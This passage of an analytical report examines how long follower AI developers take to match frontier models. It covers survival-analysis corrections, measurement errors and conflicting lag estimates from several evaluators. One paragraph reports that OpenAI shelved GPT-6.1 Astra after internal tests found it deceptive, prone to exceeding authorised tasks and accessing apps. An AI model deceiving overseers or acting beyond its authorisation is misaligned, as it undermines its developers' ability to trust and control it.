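Here d_j is the number of results that followers matched at time t_j, and n_j is the number still unmatched and under observation just before t_j. An unmatched result counts towards n_j for as long as researchers have followed it, then drops out without counting as a match. The table applies the formula to 30 old results and 30 results from 15 months ago, using the same three matching times.

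| Months after the leader's result | Old results | Results from 15 months ago |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 of 30 matched, S = 2/3 | 10 of 30 matched, S = 2/3 |
| 12 | 10 of 20 matched, S = 1/3 | 10 of 20 matched, S = 1/3 |
| 15 | no change | observation ends with 10 unmatched |
| 24 | 10 of 10 matched, S = 0 | not yet known |

The two columns agree wherever both have values, so the false fall in catch-up times has gone. The median, the time by which followers have matched half the results, is 12 months in both groups. Researchers can't calculate an ordinary average for the recent group, but they can compare averages up to a common time limit by taking the area under each curve up to that limit. This measure is called the restricted mean survival time, and *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses it to compare AI agents over a fixed number of steps. With a limit of 15 months,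 the area is 6 × 1 + 6 × 2/3 + 3 × 1/3, or 11 months, for both groups.

The method can't show what happens after observation ends. Fifteen months of data are equally consistent with the last ten results being matched after 24 months, after ten years or never. Seaman and colleagues warn that a formula may fit the observed part perfectly and still be wrong about the rest.

The method also assumes that the results that researchers stop following are no harder to match than the others. METR's time-horizon series went months without a new Chinese model, which suggests that AI benchmarks may break this assumption. If testers skip follower models because they look weak, the missing cases are probably the slow ones, and the estimated interval will still be too short.

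Seaman and colleagues describe a partial repair for lists that contain only completed cases. The method works backwards from the longest matching time, and for each time it uses only results old enough for a match that slow to have appeared. Applied to the 30 old results and the 20 recent matches, it correctly gives each of the three matching times a chance of one third. But it assumes matching times have stayed the same, so pooling old and recent results this way can't test whether the times have shrunk.

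Right truncation affected o1-preview most when R1 had just come out. In January 2025, no interval starting from o1-preview could be longer than 4.3 months, however slow followers usually were. Slower matches have since had time to appear, and DeepSeek took 8.5 months to equal o1-preview on a combined score. Right truncation is now a greater risk for the newest results. Cloutier and colleagues' intervals of 4.8 and 6 months start from models that leaders released in late 2025. Their comparison has no interval for harder results from 2026, such as Claude Mythos Preview's hacking scores.

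### A record of failed attempts

*Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (Raff, 2020) analyzes a rare AI research dataset that includes the failures. Over eight years, Edward Raff tried to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers by writing his own code, and he succeeded with 162. He could work out how long 90 of the successes took, using start dates from his reference manager and end dates from his public code. The mean was 218.8 days, but the median was only 53.5 because some papers took years.

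Anyone who looked only at those 90 papers would conclude that reproducing a paper usually takes less than two months. If the 72 successes without known times took about as long, Raff reproduced only 32% of all 255 papers within 53.5 days.

He kept the 93 failures as censored cases. He had no record of how long he had worked on them, so he assumed 218.8 days for each. Using the median instead gave similar results. He left out the 72 undated successes because he could not use them in a survival analysis.

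In Raff's simple model, a paper's year of publication had no effect on reproduction time, while a more flexible model that fitted the data better showed the time rising since 2005. Neither result suggests that copying published research was getting faster, but one person made all the attempts, with interruptions he could not measure. In his original study, *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), Raff also acknowledges that he chose papers that interested him and excluded any whose released code he had already looked at.

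### The fastest of many followers

A catch-up interval usually ends when any follower matches the leader, so it belongs to the fastest one. Suppose each follower's matching time is independent of the others and follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 24 months, which means that its chance of succeeding next month is the same however long it has been trying. With n followers, the chance that none has succeeded after t months is

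exp(−n·t / 24),

and the average wait for the first match is 24/n months. This is 12 months with two followers and 3 months with eight, although no follower has become any faster. Under these assumptions, the fall from 16.3 months for GPT-4 to 4.3 for o1-preview would need just under four times as many followers and no other change.

The real effect is probably smaller, because followers are not independent. They read the same papers, depend on the same chips and sometimes learn from the same leader's outputs. If all eight followers always finished together, the first would arrive after 24 months, the same as if there were only one. A minimum development time would also weaken the effect. If every follower needs at least four months, plus an average of 20 more, the first of two arrives after 14 months and the first of eight after 6.5.

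A leader that wants to know how long it will be alone with a capability cares about the first match, and having many followers does shorten its advantage. A government worried about hackers also needs to know when the first dangerous model will be available to anyone.

The same figure misleads someone who wants to know how hard a result is to copy or how far behind a particular company is. It is also a poor measure of how widely a capability has spread. With eight followers in the original example, the first match takes 3 months on average, but the fifth takes about 21.

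Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, found a much longer decline of this kind. They studied 46 major product innovations in the United States and measured the time from each product's commercial introduction to the start of entry by competitors. The average fell from almost 33 years at the turn of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products from 1967 to 1986. They attribute the fall mainly to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, which reduced the first firm's cost advantage, and say that growing markets also contributed. A growing market attracts more potential competitors, so some of the fall may come from the same crowd effect.

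Right truncation is unlikely to explain a fall that large. Suppose the typical interval had stayed at 33 years, with exponentially distributed times, and Agarwal and Gort had recorded competitors until their paper appeared in 2001. The completed intervals would then average about 14 years for products from 1967 and 7 years for products from 1986, both well above 3.4 years.

### Seven landmark results

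Choosing results by how they looked when they appeared, and only then checking whether anyone matched them, would give a fairer sample. The list below follows this rule. Each result had to be the first in its field to reach the level of strong human players, or to go far beyond earlier systems on a task that other groups were already working on. A match had to pass a similar test, and each interval started when the leader showed the result in public.

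| Result | What it did | First shown | First public match | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (DeepMind) | beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players | March 2016 | Tencent's Fine Art beat a leading professional, March 2017 | 12 months |
| OpenAI Five | beat the world champions at Dota 2, a team video game | April 2019 | none known | over 7 years |
| AlphaStar (DeepMind) | reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II with all three of its armies | October 2019 | none known on the same terms | about 7 years |
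| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | far exceeded earlier language models in size and range | May 2020 | DeepMind's Gopher, published December 2021 | 19 months |
| AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind) | won a blind contest in predicting protein shapes by a wide margin | November 2020 | OpenFold, a version trained from scratch, 2022 | 18 to 24 months |
| Cicero (Meta) | ranked in the top 10% of human players in an online league of Diplomacy, a game of negotiation | November 2022 | none known on the same terms | about 4 years |
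| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | made one of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had measured | April 2026 | perhaps GPT-5.5 the same month; no open-weight model by mid-August | weeks for closed models; over 4 months for open-weight ones |

Six of these results are more than two years old. Followers matched three of them within two years, taking about a year and a half on average. That average leaves out the other three, which remain unmatched after roughly four to seven years. The catch-up dates also don't show how far the leader had advanced. By the time Fine Art won, an improved AlphaGo had already beaten top professionals 60 times in a row online.

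The count depends on the definition of a match. In late 2020, two Chinese teams reported StarCraft agents that had beaten players at Grandmaster, the game's top rank, in tests, but under narrower conditions than AlphaStar's. If their work counts, followers matched four of the six.

The list is too small and varied to show a trend. It has one result from each of seven fields and leaves out other fields that would qualify, such as poker and image generation. It also contains famous results, and a result that nobody cared to copy is less likely to become famous.

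### Nobody could, or nobody tried

Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, by Ben Cottier, examined how other developers caught up with GPT-3. It found only two explicit attempts to replicate the model, one of which had succeeded by late 2022. The successful attempt, Meta's OPT-175B, arrived 23 months after GPT-3. It was on average about 2% less accurate than GPT-3 on 14 shared benchmarks, which only just met Cottier's threshold for an equally good model, a threshold he calls somewhat arbitrary. The other attempt, GPT-NeoX by the volunteer collective EleutherAI, did not succeed.

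The obstacles differed between followers. Cottier concluded that computing power was the main barrier overall, followed by expertise. He estimated that GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million and OPT-175B's about $1.7 million, and attributed most of the difference to better chips and shared software. Smaller developers may therefore be able to copy a result that they couldn't afford to copy two years earlier. Google and DeepMind already had the chips and the engineers. Cottier thinks they were held back because they hadn't realised how useful such models were until GPT-3 showed them. DeepMind had built Gopher seven months after GPT-3's publication, according to Gopher's documentation, but didn't publish it for another year, so a match can also exist for months without appearing in any list.

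The game results that nobody copied seem to reflect a lack of interest more than a lack of ability. Tencent built a system that beat professional players at Honor of Kings, a team game similar to Dota 2, soon after OpenAI Five's win. A rival with that skill could probably have taken on Dota 2, but would have spent a great deal on computing to repeat a demonstration OpenAI had already made. Meta published Cicero's code, so researchers who wanted such a system could start from the original. DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's code in July 2021, and the OpenFold team copied the system mainly to get a version they could train themselves.

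There is strong evidence that followers are trying to catch up in hacking, since Z.ai promoted GLM-5.3 on its hacking scores. Kimi K3's results on ExploitBench show that the hardest part of hacking can still be out of reach. An interval that is still open is therefore some evidence of difficulty here, though the observation period is short.

Raff measured time from when he began work on a paper, so his times show how hard a paper was to reproduce. Catch-up intervals start when the leader shows a result, so they also include the time before anyone tries to match it. That waiting time belongs in an estimate of how long a leader will be alone, but not in an estimate of how long followers need. Treating Dota 2 as a result that followers failed to match for seven years would make them look much slower than they are.

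Leaving out unmatched results matters most where many followers want a skill and some still can't reach it. This fits the hardest parts of hacking better than school mathematics or ordinary programming, where several followers compete and match new results quickly.

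## What other errors change the measured interval, and in which direction?

DeepMind's year-long delay in publishing Gopher stretched its interval behind GPT-3 from about seven months to 19. A delay on the follower's side makes an interval look longer than it is, and a delay on the leader's side makes it look shorter. If h_L and h_F are the months that leader and follower let pass between finishing a model and showing it, the measured interval is

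M = L − (h_L − h_F),

where L is the time between the two finishing dates. Equal delays cancel out.

### Models that leaders hold back

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, so an interval measured from the announcement is up to six weeks too short. The early version may have been weaker than the final one, which would make the error smaller. If DeepSeek or Moonshot also tests its models internally for six weeks, there is no error.

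Anthropic announced the model but, because of its hacking ability, offered it only to organisations that maintain important software. In June the company released Claude Fable 5. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes Fable 5 as a public version of the newer Mythos 5 with extra safeguards. Counting only models on general sale would start the interval more than three months after Anthropic's staff first had a model of this kind.

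Intervals measured from public release dates miss models that are never released. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor and tended to go beyond the tasks that OpenAI had authorised. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help. A follower that matches GPT-6 Astra could therefore appear level with OpenAI's best model when it is not. However, a model that ignores its instructions is also less useful to OpenAI, so the hidden lead may be worth less than the model's scores would suggest.

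Epoch AI can rate only models with enough public benchmark results, so its index may miss a withheld model. CAISI was able to include Mythos Preview when it assessed GLM-5.2. It also tested the closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off. Public versions keep these safeguards, which are filters around the model that block dangerous requests. An outside tester who gives a public version hacking tasks may therefore be partly measuring the filters, which makes the leader look weaker and the follower closer.

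### Faults that make followers look worse

Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store the data. METR and Epoch AI have both done this. A bug in the host's software can lower a model's score without anyone noticing. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, the top ECI score rose by roughly one point a month, so a bug that lowers a follower's score by one point adds about a month to its measured lag. Epoch AI's table includes results from outside hosts for Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7, combined with results from the developers' own services into a single score per model.

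CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers instead of using outside hosts. For GLM-5.2, it used a compressed version that stores each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version. It then reproduced Z.ai's published scores on GPQA Diamond and a maths contest, which makes a serious fault unlikely. But those tests use short questions. On long tasks, a model's score also depends on the software that runs it and on how much text it may produce. CAISI's fixed budgets could suit a concise model but cut off one that needs more attempts.

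The number of models tested on each side also matters, because the first model to pass a threshold has usually been lucky, an effect known as the winner's curse. If testers run more closed models than open-weight ones, the closed side gets more chances at a lucky score. Suppose they test five closed models of equal ability and two open-weight ones, and chance gives each score a standard deviation of three points. The best closed score will be about 3.5 points too high on average, and the best open-weight score about 1.7 points too high. If leaders gain two points a month on that test, the difference lengthens the measured lag by almost a month. Testers can make the imbalance worse by running closed models at several settings, and Epoch AI's table has at least five for Claude Opus 4.6.

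Leading developers' exposure to FrontierMath and ARC-AGI questions may lengthen the measured lag. It affects four of the eight held-out benchmarks in the WeirdML team's study. CAISI's method has the same imbalance. CAISI has to send its secret questions to a cloud service to test a closed model, but it runs DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models itself, so those developers never see the questions. Access doesn't prove that a developer trained on the questions, and how many points that would add is hard to estimate.

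### A match that falls between two releases

Leaders release models every few weeks or months, so a follower's score rarely matches an earlier leader's exactly. scaling01 points out that measuring the lag from the next model above the follower makes it too short, while measuring from the next model below makes it too long. Kimi K2.6 scored between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro on the ECI, and its lag is 8.4 months counting from GPT-5 and 5.0 months counting from Gemini 3 Pro. If the frontier had risen in a straight line between those two releases, it would have reached K2.6's score in late September 2025, for a lag of 6.8 months.

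scaling01 prefers to fit smooth lines through the scores of leaders and followers and measure the distance between the lines. CAISI also fits trend lines. This removes the jumps, but it assumes that progress is steady, and a line fitted over more than a year responds slowly if the lag has recently changed.

### Followers that are closed too

Comparing open-weight models with closed ones leaves out the closed rivals that catch up fastest. In Epoch AI's table, Gemini 3 Pro took the lead on 18 November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed it 23 days later. Google's lead over open-weight models lasted at least five months. Similarly, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex both came out on 5 February 2026, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro passed them two weeks later.

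Developing a leading model takes longer than three weeks, so OpenAI must have been close to finishing GPT-5.2 when Google released Gemini 3 Pro. An interval this short mostly reflects the timing of releases. The two models' scores differ by only 0.3 points, much less than the uncertainty in either. They may be tied, which would still mean OpenAI had caught up.

A follower can drop out of the comparison by releasing a closed model, as Meta did. Meta was the follower in the best-known early case, when Llama 3.1 405B matched GPT-4, but its Muse Spark, released in April 2026, is closed. Muse Spark scored 155.1, above GPT-5.2 but slightly below Claude Opus 4.6, which puts Meta two to four months behind, depending on which of the two is the reference. Twelve days later, Kimi K2.6 was five to eight months behind by the same two methods.

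Leaving out closed Chinese models has made little difference so far. Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max scored lower than an open-weight Qwen model from two months earlier. Its closed Qwen 3.6 Plus led the best open-weight model by less than a point for a week in spring 2026. In November, Tom's Hardware reported that Alibaba had released its larger Qwen 4 only as a closed model, but the leading Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index was still the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Chinese companies start keeping their best models closed, the comparison will overstate how far behind they are.

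### CAISI as an interested party

CAISI has published some of the longest estimates of the lag, but there are two reasons to question them. Outsiders can't inspect PortBench, its secret programming test, and as of May 2026 the agency had promised a full description but not published one. CAISI also belongs to the Department of Commerce, which restricts chip exports to China. When it announced its first evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, CAISI reported a performance gap and also warned of risks to American national security.

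A national interest could push the figures in either direction. A large lead could suggest that the chip restrictions work, and a small one could justify tighter restrictions. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports that people in Washington told her they wanted stricter controls so that the American lead would grow. She also notes that many people kept describing China as catching up even though evaluations consistently showed it behind.

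CAISI's main defence is that it fixed its test suite in advance, though it could still have chosen tests that suited American models. In a rough calculation using plain percentages and equal weight for each of CAISI's five fields, Claude Opus 4.6 leads V4 Pro by 7.7 points. Without PortBench, the secret test, the lead is still 6.6 points. Most of it comes from hacking and abstract reasoning. CAISI describes its hacking test as public, and the ARC Prize Foundation, not CAISI, wrote the abstract reasoning test.

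CAISI's test suite changed between its May evaluation of V4 Pro and its July evaluation of GLM-5.2. The July suite had no abstract reasoning test, the kind on which V4 Pro had been furthest behind Opus 4.6, and it added ExploitBench, on which GLM-5.2 did badly. The overall lag was eight months for V4 Pro and six for GLM-5.2, and some of that difference may come from the change in tests.

Some of CAISI's findings also favour the Chinese models, such as its report that V4 Pro cost less to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Epoch AI, which is not a government body, estimated a longer lag in hacking than CAISI did, though for a later model.

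### The errors together

| Error | Effect on the measured interval | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Clock starts at release, not when the leader finished the model | shorter | up to 6 weeks for Mythos Preview |
| Leader withholds its best model | shorter | unknown |
| Safeguards on public versions block test tasks | shorter, mainly for hacking and biology | unknown |
| Faulty hosting or unsuitable settings for followers | longer | about a month per ECI point lost |
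| Testers run more closed models than open-weight ones | longer | almost a month in the example above |
| Leaders have had access to test questions | longer | unknown |
| Follower's score falls between two leaders' scores | either | 1.8 months too short to 1.6 too long for Kimi K2.6 |
| Comparison leaves out closed followers | longer, if the question is when any rival catches up | 23 days instead of at least 5 months for Gemini 3 Pro |
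| Evaluator has a national interest | unclear | unknown |

Of these errors, the withholding of models from release has probably changed most since 2023. According to thezvi's *Claude Mythos*, Mythos Preview was the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 that its developer did not at first release to the public at all. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra less than six months later. Both cases date from 2026, so they may make recent intervals look too short, but they can't explain why o1-preview's interval was shorter than GPT-4's.

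The delay before an ordinary release may even have hidden some of that fall. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before releasing it. Measured between the dates the models finished training, the 16-month interval from GPT-4 to Llama 3.1 405B would grow to as much as 23 months, depending on how long Meta held back its model. The fall from that interval to o1-preview's would then be larger, unless OpenAI had also held back o1-preview for about as long.

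Leaving out followers with closed models also matters more than it did in 2024, when Meta's best model was open-weight. If researchers had kept tracking Meta after it closed its best model, they would have measured a shorter interval in April 2026 than the open-weight comparison gives.

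## Has the lag kept shrinking since early 2025?

The best-known fall in the lag is from 16 months after GPT-4 to 4.3 months after o1-preview, with the second interval ending at DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025. If followers are still getting faster, later lags should be shorter still. Several groups have measured the lag more than once since then, and some found that it shrank while others found that it grew. Their methods differ so much that comparing one group's early measurement with another's later one can create a trend that neither group found.

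### Epoch AI's index

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were an average of three months behind on the ECI, with a score gap of about 7 points. Its May 2026 estimates were four months and 8 points, and it wrote in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the gap had widened slightly. But the first average covers January 2023 to October 2025, while the second covers only the first five months of 2026. The three-month average could come from a steady lag, in which case the lag hardly changed in 2026, or from one that fell from five months to one, in which case it then rose sharply.

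Epoch AI's tables of scores and release dates can be used to calculate the lag for each strong open-weight release, measured as the time since a closed model first scored at least as high. In the October 2025 edition, DeepSeek-V3 was 3.4 months behind when it came out in December 2024, and the revised R1 was 5.3 months behind in May 2025. In the May 2026 edition, Alibaba's Qwen3 model of July 2025 was 3.3 months behind, and DeepSeek-V3.2 was 7.5 months behind in December. Kimi K2.5 was 5.7 months behind in January 2026. In April, GLM-5.1 was 8.0 months behind and Kimi K2.6 was 5.0 months behind.

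These figures are noisy, partly because the models' scores are uncertain by several points and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored less than one point above the Qwen3 model. Whether the lag has grown depends on the date used for o3. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 figures count from o3's release in April 2025. On that basis the lag seems to have grown, since two of the three figures from before August 2025 are below four months and none of the 2026 figures is below five. Counting from OpenAI's announcement of o3 in December 2024 raises the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 figures to 7.1 and 11.4 months, which means the lag peaked in late 2025 and has fallen since.

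Epoch AI also compares American and Chinese models on the same index. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. That average is more than twice the three months for open-weight models over nearly the same years. Part of the difference comes from Meta, whose Llama models are open-weight but not Chinese. The rule for deciding when one model matches another may explain some of the rest, since a stricter rule alone raised Epoch AI's May figure from four months to six.

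### CAISI's successive tests

CAISI's first two reports on Chinese models give scores but no lag in months. In September 2025, CAISI found that the best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek V3.1. In December, it judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released on 6 November, only a modest improvement on V3.1. CAISI's table allows a rough estimate of the lag. Kimi K2 Thinking beat Claude Opus 4, which was 5.5 months older, on science questions and two maths contests. It scored lower than Opus 4 on SWE-bench Verified, a software repair test (56% against 67%), and on Cybench, a hacking test (40% against 47%). So it was more than 5.5 months behind in software repair and hacking, and less than that in maths.

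In 2026, CAISI began to report the lag in months. It estimated about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and about six for GLM-5.2 in June, but the test suite changed between the two estimates. In its V4 Pro report, CAISI wrote that the American frontier tends to lead the Chinese one by roughly eight months, which fits a steady lag better than a shrinking one.

### WeirdML

By August 2025, eleven months after o1-preview, no open-weight model had matched o1 on WeirdML. Håvard Ihle, who runs the benchmark, reported in June 2026 that GLM-5.2 was clearly the new best open model and ranked 16th overall. *GLM-5.2 is the new best open model* quotes his list of the models ahead of it: versions of GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, Claude Fable, Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8 and a few of Google's Gemini models. The list includes GPT-5.2, which was six months older than GLM-5.2, but not GPT-5, which was ten months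 older. If the list is complete, the lag on this benchmark was between six and ten months.

That is an improvement on the follow-up to o1, and Ihle wrote that GLM was improving faster than he had expected. He now leaned towards expecting a Chinese model at the level of Claude Mythos in less than a year, though he was still very unsure. *How far behind are open models?*, his team's broader study across 17 benchmarks, found that the lag had grown since January 2025 on both public and held-out tests, but the study ended a month before GLM-5.2 came out.

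### A lag from the Artificial Analysis index

yaroslavvb reports the steepest fall in the lag, based on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index as it stood on 17 June 2026. Of the 324 open-weight models, 23 had set a new open-weight record, and yaroslavvb matched each of these to the first closed model to reach the same score. DeepSeek V3 was 9.8 months behind Claude 3 Opus in December 2024. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind Claude Sonnet 4.6 in April 2026, and GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4 in June.

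Much of this fall depends on its starting point. The index scores old models on today's hard tests, where they do badly, and yaroslavvb warns that the order of the earliest models is noisy. Cloutier and colleagues used separate tests for each era. On the tests of its own time, DeepSeek V3 came within 1.4 points of GPT-4o, which was 7.5 months older. On Epoch AI's index, it was 3.4 months behind. DeepSeek V3's lag is therefore 9.8, about 7.5 or 3.4 months, depending on the measure, and a series that started from 3.4 would show no fall.

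The recent readings are no more reliable. V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind on this index and eight months behind on CAISI's tests. From V4 Pro to GLM-5.2, the lag rose by about a month on the Artificial Analysis index but fell by two months in CAISI's reports. Since two serious methods can show opposite changes for the same pair of models, two readings a few months apart are weak evidence of a trend.

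### The case for continued shrinking

AISI has the best evidence on the lag measured in months. In July 2026, it found GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind in hacking. Its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had put the lag at six to ten months. It used the same 70 short tasks in both periods to make the results comparable. This is a real like-for-like fall, but only in hacking, and AISI has published the 2025 results only as a range. In October, Epoch AI used different tests and estimated that the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind, which may mean that the lag has lengthened again.

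People soon made the change in AISI's ranges sound more dramatic. In NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, Srinivas Padmanabhuni, AiEnsured's chief technology officer, said, "What took 10 months now takes four." Those numbers match the longest lag in AISI's 2025 range and the shortest in its 2026 range. The midpoints fell by less, from 8 months to 5.5.

The second piece of evidence is a score gap from Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm. According to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Chinese models trailed American ones by 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported on 5 October that the gap had reached 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash,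 released in September, scored 81.1 on LiveBench, a test that mixes questions, puzzles and tasks. That was 2.3 points, or 2.8%, below the 83.4 scored by Anthropic's best model. Robert Lea, the analyst behind the figures, cautioned that such rankings shift, and only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese.

The third is the reception of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reported that it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding on Arena, the voting site where Meta had tested its Llama 4 variants. It also ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's general text ranking and costs 40% less. Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world. Cloutier and colleagues note that Kimi K3 may outscore Fable 5 on their combined measure only weeks after Fable 5's release, but they still prefer Fable 5 for daily work.

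Axios compared this with CAISI's eight-month estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro and suggested that America's lead had collapsed. But Arena's votes measure something different from CAISI's fixed test suite, so some of the apparent collapse comes from changing the measure. Even on Moonshot's own 35 tests, Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on only 12, by scaling01's count. UK AISI and CAISI found it far behind in hacking. By mid-September it had dropped to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Rank is a poor measure of lag, because several rivals can each pass a model by a single point, but the fall shows how quickly a comparison made in the week of a big release goes out of date.

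### How a score gap can shrink while the lag stays the same

Converting Bloomberg Intelligence's 3% score gap into months requires knowing when an American model first scored 81.1 on the same version of LiveBench, and the Business Times doesn't give that date. With the same 3% gap, V4.1 Flash would have been about a month behind at its September release if an American model first reached that score in August, but six months behind if one did so in March.

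The score gap can also shrink while the lag stays constant, if leaders have nearly mastered the test. Suppose scores follow the curve from item response theory, and both leader and follower gain 0.2 units of ability a month, with the follower always six months, or 1.2 units, behind. When the leader scores 77%, the follower scores 50%. Six months later they score 92% and 77%, and six months after that 97% and 92%. The gap falls from 27 points to 15 to 6. As a share of the leader's score, which Bloomberg Intelligence seems to use, it falls from 16% to 6% in the last six months.

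How much this affects LiveBench depends on the highest score a model could actually get. If a perfect model could score 100%, the compression at 83.4% is mild. The 2.3-point gap then equals 0.16 units of ability, which would be about 4 points in the middle of the scale. But faulty questions can lower the maximum, as they did on SWE-bench Verified. If no model could score above 85%, the two models would be at 95% and 98% of the maximum, and the gap would equal 0.92 units, almost six times as much.

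CAISI's reports contain a real example. On OTIS AIME, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 14 points in the autumn of 2025, 8 in December, 3 in May 2026 and 1.4 in July, by which time GPT-5.5 had a perfect score. On SWE-bench Verified, where scores were lower, the leads were 12, 10.5 and 7 points, then 12 again in the July report, excluding Claude Mythos Preview because it was not on general sale. CAISI's settings were not identical throughout, but the gap between the same developers' models nearly closed on the test they had almost mastered and not on SWE-bench Verified.

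GSM8K, an older test of school maths, was also effectively solved. RedMonk (2026) puts this within 16 months of GPT-3.5's result in December 2022. By late 2024 an open DeepSeek model had matched Claude Sonnet's score of about 96%. RedMonk keeps such tests in its analysis only because they show how open models caught up in the past.

### Readings from autumn 2026

On 27 November, Tom's Hardware reported that Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points and that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, had 47. In June the gap between the overall leader and the best open-weight model had been 9 points, with Fable 5 at 60 and GLM-5.2 at 51. The scale must have changed between June and November, because GLM-5.2's 51 in June is higher than the 47 that led all open-weight models in November. These scores are therefore not evidence that the gap doubled.

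Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the weeks before. It added tests such as Omniscience, which measures how often a model makes things up, and Chinese models did slightly worse on the new tests. Tom's Hardware also points to a jump in the ability of Western companies' models, but the two causes can't be separated using a single pair of scores.

The article's estimate of a nine-month lag is weaker evidence than the scores. It starts from a September estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that open-weight models were three to six months behind. Tom's Hardware attributes the rise to nine months to the new distillation defences and chip restrictions but gives no calculation. The article also presents Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 as a gap in general intelligence, though Epoch AI measured only hacking.

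Raschka counted a 64-day lag for the same Kimi K3.1 Pro on a broad index. An 18-point gap and a two-month lag can both be right if the leaders improved a lot between September and November. The November scores rule out Dborin's forecast, a straight line through the Artificial Analysis lag that reached zero on 3 December 2026. Six days before that date, the best open-weight model was still 18 points behind.

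### Where the series disagree

| Series | Earlier reading | Later reading | Direction | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, ECI | 3 months (January 2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) | slightly longer | mostly public |
| CAISI, overall | about 8 months (April 2026) | about 6 months (June 2026) | shorter, but the tests changed | mostly public |
| WeirdML team, 17 benchmarks | smallest lag around January 2025 | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on held-out ones (May 2026) | longer | both, measured separately |
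| yaroslavvb, Artificial Analysis index | 9.8 months (December 2024) | 3.4 months (June 2026) | shorter | mostly public |
| Cloutier and colleagues | 8.5 months (May 2025) | 4.8 to 6 months (April to June 2026) | shorter | public |
| AISI, hacking | 6–10 months (January to September 2025) | 4–7 months (April to June 2026) | shorter | AISI's own |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, score gap | 15% (early 2026) | 3% (October 2026) | smaller gap, lag unknown | mostly public |
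| Artificial Analysis index, score gap | 9 points (June 2026) | 18 points (November 2026) | larger gap, but the scale changed | mostly public |

Several of these conflicts come only from differences in method. The last two rows can't contradict the others, because neither measures the lag in months. Much of the fall on the Artificial Analysis index comes from how low that index scores DeepSeek V3. The CAISI and Artificial Analysis estimates for V4 Pro differ by almost six months, mainly because the two organizations test different things.

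The conflict between AISI's and the WeirdML team's findings is harder to explain, since both measured the lag in months and tried to avoid tests that developers could prepare for. But they cover different periods. The lag the WeirdML team measured was shortest when R1 appeared, while AISI's earlier range averages over most of 2025, when closed models extended their lead. Both could be right if the lag was short in January 2025, grew later that year and had shrunk again by the summer of 2026.

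Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a leading company makes an advance, then the others work out how it was done and close the gap. The lag shrinks during every catch-up phase, so measuring from a peak to the next trough always shows a decline. A fair test compares one peak with the next. Only Cloutier and colleagues have tried this, and they have just three eras to compare. The next peak began in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, and by the end of November no published test had shown an open-weight model matching it in all areas.
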